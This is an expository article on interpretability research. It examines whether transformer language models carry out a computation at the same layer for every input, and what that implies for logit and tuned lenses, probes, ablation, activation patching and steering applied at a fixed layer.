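# Input-dependent depth of computation in transformers, and the limits of probes, ablations and steering at a fixed layer

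## Layers, readouts and what counts as the location of a computation

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of layers, usually several dozen, always in the same order. Interpretability research studies what happens inside them. Many of its tools work at one layer, which a researcher picks in advance and uses for every input. The tool might be a classifier that checks the output of layer 12 for signs of deception, or a vector that a developer adds at layer 20 to make a chatbot more candid. Using a fixed layer makes more sense if a given computation happens at about the same layer each time than if the layer changes with the input.

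Suppose a model with 32 layers is given two prompts, "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "Tourists who want to see the Colosseum book a flight to". For both, it needs the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome. A researcher has trained a small classifier on the output of layer 15 to detect whether the model has retrieved that fact. If the model retrieves it by layer 12 on the first prompt and by layer 19 on the second, which never mentions a city, the classifier detects it only on the first. The model answers "Rome" both times, but the researcher may wrongly conclude that the second answer didn't come from that fact. The layer numbers here are only illustrative. Researchers disagree about how often real models behave this way, partly because they have different ideas of what it means for something to happen at a layer.

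### The residual stream

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then computes an update and adds it:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

Here hₗ₋₁ stands for the vectors that arrive at layer *l*, one per token position, and fₗ for everything the layer computes. An attention step first brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward network (often called an MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examines models in which each of these steps works on a rescaled copy of the vector and adds its result to the original. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named the vector that accumulates these results the residual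 stream, and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets all the layers exchange information.

Writing out the updates one after another gives

hₗ = h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₁) + … + fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

so the state after layer 20 is the original token vector plus twenty updates. The update from layer 5 is still one of the terms in that sum, which is why layer 21, or a researcher's classifier, can pick it up there. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to constructing transformers by hand, compares the arrangement to a program in which each line sets variables that all later lines can use.

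In a trained model, this persistence is only the default. A later layer can cancel an earlier update by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) describes a case similar to the Colosseum example, in which prompts asked for either an element's atomic number or its group in the periodic table. In the early and middle layers, the group was about equally easy to decode for both kinds of prompt. In the late layers, it became harder to decode if the prompt had asked for the atomic number, so the depth to which the group stayed readable depended on the question.

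### Tools that decode a state and tools that change it

A readout is any method that decodes an intermediate state. The best known is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*. At the top of the stack, a transformer normalises the final state and multiplies it by an output matrix U, which yields a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same two operations to the state at an earlier layer:

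LogitLens(hₗ) = Norm(hₗ) U

This is equivalent to setting all the later updates to zero and reading the resulting prediction. In the 48-layer GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that this prediction was often close to the final one long before the last layer. One exception was a passage that required repeating the rare word "plasma", where the right token appeared only in the very last layers.

Nothing in the architecture guarantees that the lens will work. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer, keep all the information and leave the lens with gibberish, as nostalgebraist pointed out. The additive update makes that less likely, because a layer that adds little leaves the coordinates much as they were. But the coordinates do drift with depth, and Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, corrected for this with a linear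 map that they fitted separately for each layer:

TunedLensₗ(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

The matrix Aₗ translates from the coordinates of layer *l* to those of the final layer, and the vector bₗ stands in for the updates that the logit lens sets to zero. To fit them, Belrose and colleagues freeze the model and minimise the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the lens's prediction and the model's final one. Because the lens is trained to match the model's output rather than the correct answer, a well-fitted tuned lens should be wrong where the model is wrong. Both lenses have biases, which matter a good deal when interpreting an early correct readout. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also describes a newer, related method, the Jacobian lens, whose linear map comes from the average effect that a small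 change at layer *l* has on the final state.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to predict a property from a model's internal states, such as whether a statement is true or a request is dangerous. Most probes are linear, with predictions of the form g(Whₗ + b). Researchers can train a probe to predict any property they can label, whereas the lenses return only tokens. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the internal states, but not whether the model uses it.

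To find out what a model uses, researchers intervene on its internal states. Ablation removes a component or a layer by setting its output to zero or to its average over a dataset. Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which one runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves its internal states, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one chosen state with the saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that state carried some information about the landmark. Patching leaves unchanged whatever the two prompts have in common, such as the language and the grammar. Steering uses an intervention to control behaviour. A developer adds a vector v to the residual stream, so that hₗ becomes hₗ + αv, where α sets the strength. Often, v is the average state on examples that show the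 behaviour minus the average on examples that do not.

### Readable, produced, still needed

The question "At which layer does the model compute that the Colosseum is in Rome?" could be about the first layer where the result is readable. It could also be about the layers that produce the result, meaning the layers whose updates the model needs to answer correctly. Or it could be about the last layer at which a particular state must still hold the information for the answer to be correct.

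The answers can differ on a single prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) traces how models complete sentences like this one. In the lower layers, feed-forward networks enrich the state at the subject's position with many of its attributes, which for the Colosseum might include Rome, Italy and amphitheatre. Later, attention extracts the attribute that the sentence calls for. With made-up layer numbers, it could go like this:

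- The feed-forward networks of layers 4 to 9 write the attributes at the Colosseum position. A probe there first detects Rome at layer 6, before they have finished.
- Attention at layer 18 carries Rome to the final position, where the model makes its prediction.
- The logit lens, applied at the final position, first ranks Rome top at layer 21.

Rome is first readable at layer 6 or layer 21, depending on the readout and the position. Layers 4 to 9 and layer 18 produce the answer. The answer depends on the state at the Colosseum position until layer 18. If a researcher erases that state at layer 25, the model still answers Rome, even though a probe would have found Rome there just before the erasure.

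The readout depth of a result is the first layer at which a given readout yields it on a given input. The causal depth is the range of layers in which changing a state changes the result on that input, and it depends on which state one changes. Swapping in the Louvre's state at the Colosseum position alters the answer even at layer 1, before the model has retrieved any facts, because the later layers then process a different landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch at one layer carries over the results of all the layers below it. A successful patch therefore shows that the information has arrived by that layer, but gives little evidence about which layer produced it. Finding the layers that produced it requires ablating or patching the individual updates fₗ. Csordás and colleagues find the upper end of the range with residual erasure, in which they replace one token's state at one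 layer with an uninformative average and look for the layer beyond which this no longer affects the answer.

A feature can be readable many layers before patching it has much effect. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, play both sides of research-planning conversations. The characters ranged from high-school student to professor, and none stated their credentials. A probe for the partner's level of expertise was most accurate at layer 8, at 79% against 25% by chance, and was close to chance by layer 40. Okamoto and Sarti also took pairs of conversations that differed only in one participant's expertise and added the difference between the model's states at a chosen layer. This moved a readout at the last layer by 1% of the full gap when done at layer 8, and by 86% at layer 36. Some of that rise is due to the method, since a later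 patch includes the results of more computation and leaves fewer layers to override it. The corpus is also small, at 28 synthetic dialogues. Still, an intervention at layer 8, chosen because the probe did best there, would have had almost no effect on the readout.

Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision transformers that count objects, patching some middle-layer states flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them. Probes may also decode information that the model doesn't use at any layer. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) tested whether a small model uses three properties of nested brackets that probes could decode from it. Removing the states that encoded nesting depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the most recent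 unclosed bracket ruined it.

### How researchers choose a layer

Barez and colleagues note that for probes and steering vectors, finding the location usually means finding the layer or token position where the tool works best. Researchers try many layers, average each layer's scores over a dataset and keep the layer with the best average. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, tests every second layer from about a quarter to four fifths of the way up the model and keeps the one with the best validation score.

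Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, searched the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately for the best layer to probe and the best layers to steer. They chose the layer where the probe best separated examples with and without a behaviour, and the five adjacent layers where the steering vector most shifted the model's own yes-or-no judgement of a transcript. For deception, the best probe layer was 12, within the best steering range of layers 11 to 15. The probe did best at layer 19 for sycophancy and layer 20 for awareness of high stakes, while steering did best at layers 6 to 10 for both. So even on average, the best layer for reading a behaviour can lie well above the best layers for changing it.

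Write sᵢ(*l*) for the tool's score on input *i* at layer *l*. The usual procedure picks the layer *m* that maximises the average over all N inputs,

(1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ(*l*)

and then uses *m* every time. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, point out that this treats the best location as the same for all inputs. In practice a weaker assumption would do, namely that *m* is good enough on each input even where some other layer is better. The average cannot confirm either assumption. Suppose layer 15 scores 0.9 on four inputs out of five and 0.1 on the remaining one, while layer 20 scores 0.7 on all of them. Layer 15 wins by 0.74 to 0.70, and the tool fails on a fifth of its inputs.

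Near-ties between layers are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeated its layer selection on 50 random splits of the data and chose layer 30 on 16 of them, layer 29 on 13 and layer 33 on 8. The information may stay readable over many layers once it is written, so that a probe works about equally well at any of them. Or some inputs may be easier to read at layer 29 and others at layer 33, with the differences cancelling out in the mean. Occasionally the scores are high enough to tell these explanations apart. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe was nearly perfect on its training distribution at every layer from 11 to 20, so few of those inputs could be readable at only one of these layers. Otherwise, telling the two explanations apart requires scores for individual inputs.

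An oracle layer choice tries every layer on each input and keeps the one that scores best against the known answer, which is impossible in actual use. Its average score can never be lower than that of the best fixed layer, because on each input it scores at least as well as that layer. If the scores are noisy, it will usually do better even when every input has the same true best layer. An oracle's advantage is therefore weak evidence by itself that computations move between layers from one input to another.

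There are three main views of how much the location of a computation varies between inputs. The first is that each layer does the same kind of work on every input, so layer 15, if well chosen, should work for both Colosseum prompts. Csordás and colleagues supply much of the evidence for this view. The second is that easy predictions settle in early layers and hard ones in late layers, as Belrose and colleagues found for examples that take many training steps to learn. If so, the layer-15 probe should fail mainly on the harder prompts. The third is that a model can carry out the same step at several depths, so the probe may fail on prompts that are no harder than the ones it gets right.

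## The case that each layer does the same job on every input

Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, which stay the same for every prompt. If the feed-forward network of layer 9 links the Colosseum to Rome, no other layer can make that link unless training has stored a second copy there. Copies use up capacity, and one at layer 15 would have to work on vectors that several more layers have altered. It would therefore be natural for each kind of work to happen at the same depth on every prompt. The amount of work at that depth could still vary, since a layer that looks up landmarks would contribute little to processing a sentence about tax law.

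Models differ in their number of layers, so people who hold this view usually speak of relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.5, so on this view they should do similar work.

### Four stages of inference

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, or swapped two neighbouring layers. The models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy without retraining. But deleting the first layer ruined every model's predictions, and swapping the last two layers did the same in some models. In the middle layers, neither change did much harm, and swapping did less than deleting.

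This seems to count against a fixed schedule, because deleting a layer with its own job should leave that job undone. Lad and colleagues suggest that neighbouring layers share their work. They found blocks of adjacent layers with similar states when they compared the states at different layers. They propose four stages, which they trace in 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

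The first layers join tokens into words and names, which the paper calls detokenization. These layers attend mostly to nearby tokens. For example, one attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B carries information from the earlier pieces of a long word such as "refurbishments" to its last piece. The next layers do feature engineering, in which they compute what the words mean in context. A probe that detects whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences gets more accurate through these layers and peaks around the middle of the model. The logit lens prediction is still very uncertain at that point.

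From about the midpoint, in the stage called prediction ensembling, the model turns these features into candidates for the next token. Prediction neurons, which raise the scores of particular tokens, become common and are densest roughly 85% of the way through the model. Suppression neurons, which lower scores, outnumber them in the last layers, a stage Lad and colleagues call residual sharpening. Running a block of layers from the second half twice made the final prediction more confident, as expected if those layers sharpen it.

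The stages come from averages over many tokens. Lad and colleagues write that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that single tokens may follow their own paths. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, they also moved feed-forward networks from the feature engineering stage one place earlier. The output of a moved network was more like that of the layer it replaced than like its own usual output, so what a network does in this stage seems to depend partly on the state it receives. Networks from the second half mostly kept their usual output when moved.

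*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) argues that most layers do much the same thing, and that adding layers reduces error mainly because the model averages over more of them. Predicting a factual statement still requires two groups of layers with different functions, but the model can average over the layers within each group. If so, each step in the schedule would be carried out by a group of layers rather than a single layer.

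### What the two halves of a model do

Csordás and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, using ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. They chose maths because it was the main exception to earlier findings that models tolerate having layers skipped or reordered. One earlier group had removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its MMLU score, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but the model got worse at maths. Maths should therefore be the task most likely to require one layer to build on another.

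They first divided the length of each layer's update by the length of the residual stream it is added to. This ratio stays fairly steady through the first half of the model, drops sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rises again in the last few layers. The ratio should decline somewhat as updates accumulate and the residual stream grows, but this growth alone would not explain a sudden drop.

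The direction of the updates also changes at about the same depth. Through much of the first half of the network, they point partly against the residual stream, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing features. In the second half they point along it, which strengthens what is already there. The interpretation is imprecise, because an update that erases one feature while writing another can produce the same measurement as one that only erases.

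Skipping layers gives more direct evidence. To skip layer *s*, Csordás and colleagues pass its input on unchanged and let the rest of the model run. Write uₗ for the update of a later layer *l* in the normal run and ūₗ for its update in the run with the skip. The effect of *s* on *l* is

‖uₗ − ūₗ‖ / ‖uₗ‖

and they keep the largest value over all token positions and prompts. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later updates a great deal, whereas skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the model's output. They seem to adjust the prediction side by side, without depending much on one another.

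In a second version of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only at tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect only on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model now had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. Later tokens can draw on earlier ones only through attention, so what the second half adds at one token is of little use to the tokens that follow. The logit lens also starts to converge on the final prediction about halfway through the model. They conclude that the first half gathers information and builds on it, while the second half refines the next-token prediction.

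They used residual erasure to look at individual prompts. If a model solves a sum in several steps, each in a later layer than the one before, the numbers for the last step should remain necessary to a greater depth than the numbers for the first. This did not happen in Llama 3.1 8B on an arithmetic prompt, where all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the model and hardly any mattered after that. The result was less clear for a question that required two facts, though erasure in the second half of the model again had little effect. Qwen 3 models needed the tokens until later layers, but they also did not need the tokens for later steps to a greater depth than those for earlier steps.

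### The same order in different models

If a layer's relative depth predicts its function, layers at the same relative depth in a small model and a large one should correspond. Csordás and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's state from the smaller one's. The predictions were best between layers at about the same relative depth. They infer that the larger model does the same computation as the smaller one in smaller steps. They tested only this pair of models, and the training took 80 GPU-days.

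Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 models from five developers, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and found, for every text and layer, the ten other texts with the most similar states. Two layers count as similar if they agree on these neighbours. For an article about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of the ten. Layer 30 of the Llama model shared none of its neighbours with layer 10, but shared six with layer 40 of the Gemma model. In every pair of models, agreement was generally highest between layers at corresponding depths.

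The layers correspond only approximately, however. Layer 10 of 32 is at a relative depth of 0.31 and layer 20 of Gemma's 42 is at 0.48, so Wolfram and Schein describe the sequence as stretched and squeezed to fit each architecture. Qwen 3 32B departs from the sequence further. Csordás and colleagues found that its layers hardly build on one another's results from previous tokens until around layer 40, where a single layer brings most of the earlier information together. The model may well keep to this schedule on every input, but scaling up a layer number from a smaller model would be a poor way to predict when each step happens.

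Agreement between models also does not show whether depth varies with the input. If two models both retrieved a fact in an early layer on a plain prompt and in a late layer on an awkward one, their states would still match best at equal relative depth on both prompts.

### Harder problems at the same depth

The most direct test is to give a model problems of different difficulty and see whether the important layers move. Csordás and colleagues summarise their position with a depth score,

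d = Σₗ l·eₗ / Σₗ eₗ

where eₗ is the importance of layer *l*, measured by how much skipping it at earlier tokens affects later ones. In a model with four layers whose importances are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10 = 2. With the importances reversed it is 30/10 = 3. If harder problems use later layers, their score should be higher.

They computed the score for MATH, a set of competition-style problems sorted by difficulty, and for MQuAKE, whose questions require a known number of hops, or steps in a chain of facts. They used 20 random examples at each level. The score stayed flat as problems got harder and questions required more hops, in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and in three Qwen 3 models. Small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more depth for later steps, especially MoEUT, a design that reuses its layers, so the flat result may not hold for every transformer.

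Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated much of this on 12 models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 28 to 64 layers. They compared three datasets: HellaSwag (choosing the sensible ending to a short passage), GSM8K, and the much harder AIME 2024 mathematics contest. Effective depth is their term for the layer at which a model stops building features and starts refining its prediction. They estimate it in three ways. The first is the layer where the updates switch from opposing the residual stream to reinforcing it. The second is the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum. The third is the layer where the logit lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3.

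Their results for two of the base models, with layers numbered from 0, are as follows.

| Model | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers) | Updates change sign | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| | KL divergence halves | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| | Top five overlap | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers) | Updates change sign | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| | KL divergence halves | 60 | 57 | 59 |
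| | Top five overlap | 61 | 59 | 60 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models do not use more layers for harder tasks. By the first measure, though, the change comes later on AIME than on HellaSwag in 7 of the 12 models, and earlier in none. Difficulty is an unlikely explanation, because AIME is also harder than GSM8K, yet the change comes later on AIME in only three models, earlier in four and at the same layer in five. The kind of text may matter more, since GSM8K and AIME are both maths. The choice of measure certainly matters more, since the first and last rows differ by 15 layers for the 14B model on GSM8K, compared with a difference of at most three layers between datasets.

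The estimates are also noisy. For one 1.5B model, the KL measure gives layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME, and Hu and colleagues describe the lens measures as somewhat unstable. They also found no consistent increase in effective depth between ordinary models and versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning. They think the reasoning versions do better because they reason over more tokens.

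Two studies from 2026 give partial evidence against this. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found that some larger pretrained models need fewer layers on easier family-relations problems. In *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, Cui and Luo (2026) applied the layer-skipping test to models working as agents, which call tools and respond to the results over several turns. In the first turn of a coding task, the middle and deep layers of Qwen3-30B-Thinking had little influence on later tokens, much as Csordás and colleagues found. By the fourth turn, layers 10 to 45 had a strong influence.

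Cui and Luo attribute the change to the growing complexity of the task. They saw it again in other trajectories and in a second model reading the same text, but neither check controls for the length of the input. The input gets longer with every turn, and they take the largest effect over all token positions. That maximum tends to rise when there are more positions, even if the model processes each one just as before. The result is a reason to doubt that short maths prompts represent everything models do, but it is weak evidence that any particular computation moved to a deeper layer.

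### What maxima and averages say about one input

Csordás and colleagues had a good reason to prefer maxima to means. A late layer might matter only on the rare problem that requires a long computation. If one token in a thousand depends heavily on layer 60, the mean will barely change, but the maximum will show it. The low maxima in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B are therefore evidence about individual inputs. Later tokens did not depend much on most of these layers at any of the positions tested, on any of the ten problems.

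A maximum is less useful for comparing easy problems with hard ones. Suppose layer 60 has a large effect on one of 20 easy problems and on all 20 hard ones. The maximum and the layer's contribution to the depth score are the same for both groups, although the model uses the layer far more often on the hard problems. Averaging over each group would reveal the difference.

Maxima can also exaggerate a change. After Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, the maximum effects suggested that the model computed much more deeply than before. When they looked at individual problems, they found the change only in the last one or two tokens before the answer.

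The depth score also counts only effects on later tokens, so it would miss extra work in the second half that helped the model choose only the current token. A problem that is hard for a person also doesn't necessarily require more computation per token, because a long written solution may consist of many easy predictions.

Even a perfectly measured flat score would test only whether average depth changes with difficulty. If the model carried out some step at layer 20 on half the problems at every difficulty level and at layer 40 on the other half, the average would be 30 at every level and the graph would be flat. This would be evidence against the view that hard inputs are processed later, but not against the view that the same step can happen at several depths for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

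Residual erasure avoids this problem because it works on one prompt at a time, but Csordás and colleagues show it for only a few prompts. It also doesn't show when a result first became available. In a model with 32 layers, a fact could appear at layer 8 on one prompt and layer 14 on another, while both prompts' tokens mattered until layer 16.

The evidence for a fixed schedule is therefore much stronger for broad stages than for individual layers. There is good evidence that models first gather context, then build features and finally settle the output, at least for ordinary prompts in the models people have tested. A probe at layer 12 depends on the more specific claim that the information it reads is present by that layer on every input.

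### What a fixed schedule would mean for fixed-layer tools

If each layer did the same job on every input, choosing a layer by its average score would be sound, because the best layer on a representative validation set would also be close to the best for each new input. An oracle that picked the best layer for each input would gain little except from noise. Developers could also use relative depth to move a tool between models. If a probe worked at layer 12 of 32, they could start at layer 18 of 48 in the new model, then search nearby layers in case the sequence is stretched there.

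If the two halves differ in this way, an intervention on the prompt's tokens would have to come before about the middle of the model to have much effect on the tokens that follow. The best steering ranges that Bajwa and Poesio found were all in the lower half of the model, which fits this.

On this view, fixed-layer tools would still fail sometimes, because a probe may have learned a pattern peculiar to its training data or a steering vector may be too weak. But moving the tool to another layer should not fix these failures. If the probe at layer 15 misses the Colosseum's location on some prompts, a probe trained the same way at layer 19 should miss it on mostly the same prompts.

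## The case that easy predictions settle early and hard ones late

A transformer runs every layer on every token, however easy the next token is to predict. But the prediction may settle well before the last layer, and the remaining layers then hardly change it. On the second view, easy predictions settle early and hard ones settle late. Early exit, which stops the forward pass at an intermediate layer once the prediction looks settled, relies on the same idea. If the view is right, a probe at layer 19 should detect the Colosseum's location on many of the difficult prompts where the layer-15 probe misses it.

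### Evidence from BERT and image classifiers

Some of the early evidence comes from BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes for eight linguistic tasks, such as labelling parts of speech or finding which expressions refer to the same person. Each probe could read one layer and all the layers below it, so the gain from adding layer *l* was

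Δ(*l*) = Score(*l*) − Score(*l* − 1)

They summarised each task by its expected layer, a weighted average like the depth score of Csordás and colleagues, but with these gains as the weights:

E = Σₗ l·Δ(*l*) / Σₗ Δ(*l*)

Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Within a task, probes could label many examples correctly after a few layers and others only much later. Tenney and colleagues think shallow statistics are enough to guess the easy ones. For instance, 89% of part-of-speech labels were correct at layer 0, where the probe gets words without context.

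The order did not hold for every sentence. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. After they identified it as the thing being smoked, meaning beaten, the label changed to an organisation, the sports team. In a sentence about the broadcaster China Today, they first labelled "today" as a date. In both cases, a supposedly early step came out right only after a supposedly later one had begun. Both examples come from a search for ambiguous sentences, so they don't show how often this happens.

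Even the average order is open to doubt. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, pointed out that the largest gain came in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in the first layer for six of them. The most semantic tasks also gained a little at almost every layer, so their expected layer doesn't correspond to any particular place in the model. Niu and colleagues built a probe that weights the layers separately for each sentence, and the weights varied widely. But the amount of variation changed when they retrained the probe with a different random seed, so some of it probably comes from the probe rather than from BERT.

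*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) gives a cleaner measure of when an image classifier's prediction settles for a single input. At each layer, the image is assigned the most common class among the 30 training images with the most similar states there. The prediction depth is the first layer from which the assigned class always matches the network's final answer. If the assigned classes from layer 0 upwards are dog, cat, dog, cat, cat and the network answers cat, the prediction depth is 3. Layer 1 doesn't count because the class changes back to dog at layer 2.

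Baldock and colleagues tested three kinds of network on four datasets. Images with a low prediction depth tended to be typical of their class, while those with the highest were often mislabelled or confusing. Networks also learned low-depth images earlier in training, classified them correctly more often, and gave more consistent predictions for them when retrained on different subsets of the data. Belrose and colleagues later applied the definition to language models, using the tuned lens instead of the vote.

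Prediction depth measures how early a network settles on its final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. For example, the network settled early on "aeroplane" for photographs of birds against a blue sky. For some other images, the later layers made the answer worse. Among the 100 clearest cases, the vote at layer 4 was right 98% of the time and the full network 25%. "Hard" can therefore mean several things, and an image may count as easy by prediction depth even though the network gets it wrong.

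### Following a token back through the layers

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, make the most detailed case for this view in language models. They studied GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, using the tuned lenses that Belrose and colleagues had released. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points and had the model predict the next token. If *y* is the token that the model ranks first at the last layer, they record

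min { *l* : the tuned lens ranks *y* first at layer *l* }

For example, if the model continues "Today is a sunny" with "day", they look for the earliest layer where the lens also ranks "day" first.

When the model's final prediction was a determiner, such as "the" or "a", that token first reached rank 1 at about layer 5 on average, in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B. Prepositions and punctuation also reached rank 1 early, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20 of 32. At layer 10, the lens's top token was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction when that prediction was a function word or punctuation mark.

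Gupta and colleagues then tested factual recall with prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", which the model should complete with "New York City". They kept only the tokens the model got right. In Pythia-6.9B, one-token answers first reached rank 1 at about layer 15. For three-token answers, the first token did so at about layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. A readout fixed at layer 20 would, on average, be seven layers too early for the first token. Llama3-8B showed the same pattern, though its one-token answers reached rank 1 later, at about layer 20.

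They infer that choosing the start of the answer is the hard part, and the rest then follows easily. But the three averages cover different sets of facts, from 409, 846 and 924 prompts respectively, so part of the gap could reflect which facts the model knew. They also looked at wrong answers, using another language model to find where each one ended. The third token still needed fewer layers than the first, but multi-token answers no longer needed more layers to start than one-token answers.

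These differences need not contradict the flat results of Csordás and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues. Csordás and colleagues measured how much each layer affects later tokens, and a prediction can become readable early without changing that effect. Hu and colleagues did track when the lens converges, but they averaged over whole datasets. Easy and hard texts both contain many determiners and nouns, so averaging could hide a gap of 15 layers between the two kinds of word.

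### Finding the options, then choosing one

The four models also answered questions with a fixed set of options, after seeing four worked examples in each prompt. In MMLU the answer is A, B, C or D, and in SST, a sentiment task, it is "positive" or "negative". The tuned lens showed the valid options rising to the top ranks within roughly the first half of the model, then competing for first place in the later layers. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as two phases: the model first collects the options, which is easy, then reasons about them, which is harder.

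They checked this with activation patching, which doesn't depend on the lens. They saved the state at the final position of an SST prompt and pasted it into an MMLU prompt at the same layer. After a patch in the early layers, the model still answered with one of the four letters. After a patch beyond the transition, it answered "positive" or "negative" to an MMLU question. They also used the lens to estimate where the transition lies, taking the first layer at which the valid options fill the top ranks. This estimate matched the patching result in three models but not in Llama3-8B, where "neutral" ranked near the top on sentiment questions although it was not an option, which pushed the estimate to a later layer.

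The patching is good evidence that the state at the final position determines the type of answer from about the middle of the model. It doesn't show when the model chooses between A and D. One could test that by patching between two MMLU questions with different answers and looking for the layer where the letter itself carries over.

The two phases also give little support to the idea that difficulty sets the depth. A model can hardly choose among the options before it has represented them, so it would collect them first, however hard that was. If every question goes through the same two phases at about the same layers, that is what we would expect from a fixed schedule.

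### When the default guess happens to be right

The result for determiners has a more serious problem, which is that an early guess will sometimes be right by luck if it is nearly always a common word. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the lens's top tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Gupta and colleagues call these early tokens statistical guesses, made before the model has gathered much context.

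Suppose the lens ranks "the" first at layer 5 on all of 100 prompts, and the model ends up predicting "the" on 20 of them. On Gupta and colleagues' measure, those 20 predictions reached rank 1 by layer 5. But the lens's top token at that layer is the same on the other 80 prompts. The model still has to determine which prompts call for "the", and it may do so at layer 20, just as it does for nouns. A noun can't reach rank 1 early in this way, because it is almost never the default.

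This is a real possibility, because about 80% of the first-layer guesses from the ten most frequent tokens had changed by the last layer. A researcher who saw "the" at layer 1 and treated the prediction as finished would be wrong about four times in five. The share of guesses that later change falls with depth, so a guess of "the" at layer 5 may be more reliable than one at layer 1.

An early guess can also be better than chance while using little of the sentence. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) searched Pythia and GPT-2 models of up to a billion parameters for small sets of weights that predict the next token from the current one alone. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough to reproduce such predictions with a correlation of 0.96. More of these weights were in the first feed-forward network than in any other. After "of", they would favour words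 like "the", which would often be correct. So a model can reach the right determiner at layer 1 with much less computation than it would need when the current word is no help.

Models also fall back on word frequency at the other end of the stack. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, split the final state **y** into two perpendicular parts:

**y** = λ**d** + **y**₍context₎

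Here **d** is a single direction that, on its own, would make the model predict each token about as often as it occurs in ordinary text. λ measures how strongly the prediction leans toward those frequencies. It falls as a passage goes on, stays high if the words are shuffled, and jumps back up when the text switches to an unrelated article. Liu and colleagues measured λ only at the last layer. Their result makes it plausible, but does not show, that the early layers also rely on frequency, since they have gathered little context.

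Gupta and colleagues ran a check that might seem to answer the objection. They were concerned that the tuned lens favours common tokens because these contribute most to the KL divergence that training minimises. They trained a new lens with "the" given a thousandth of its usual weight in the loss. In the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most common top token. This is reasonable evidence that the early guesses don't come only from the weighting of the loss.

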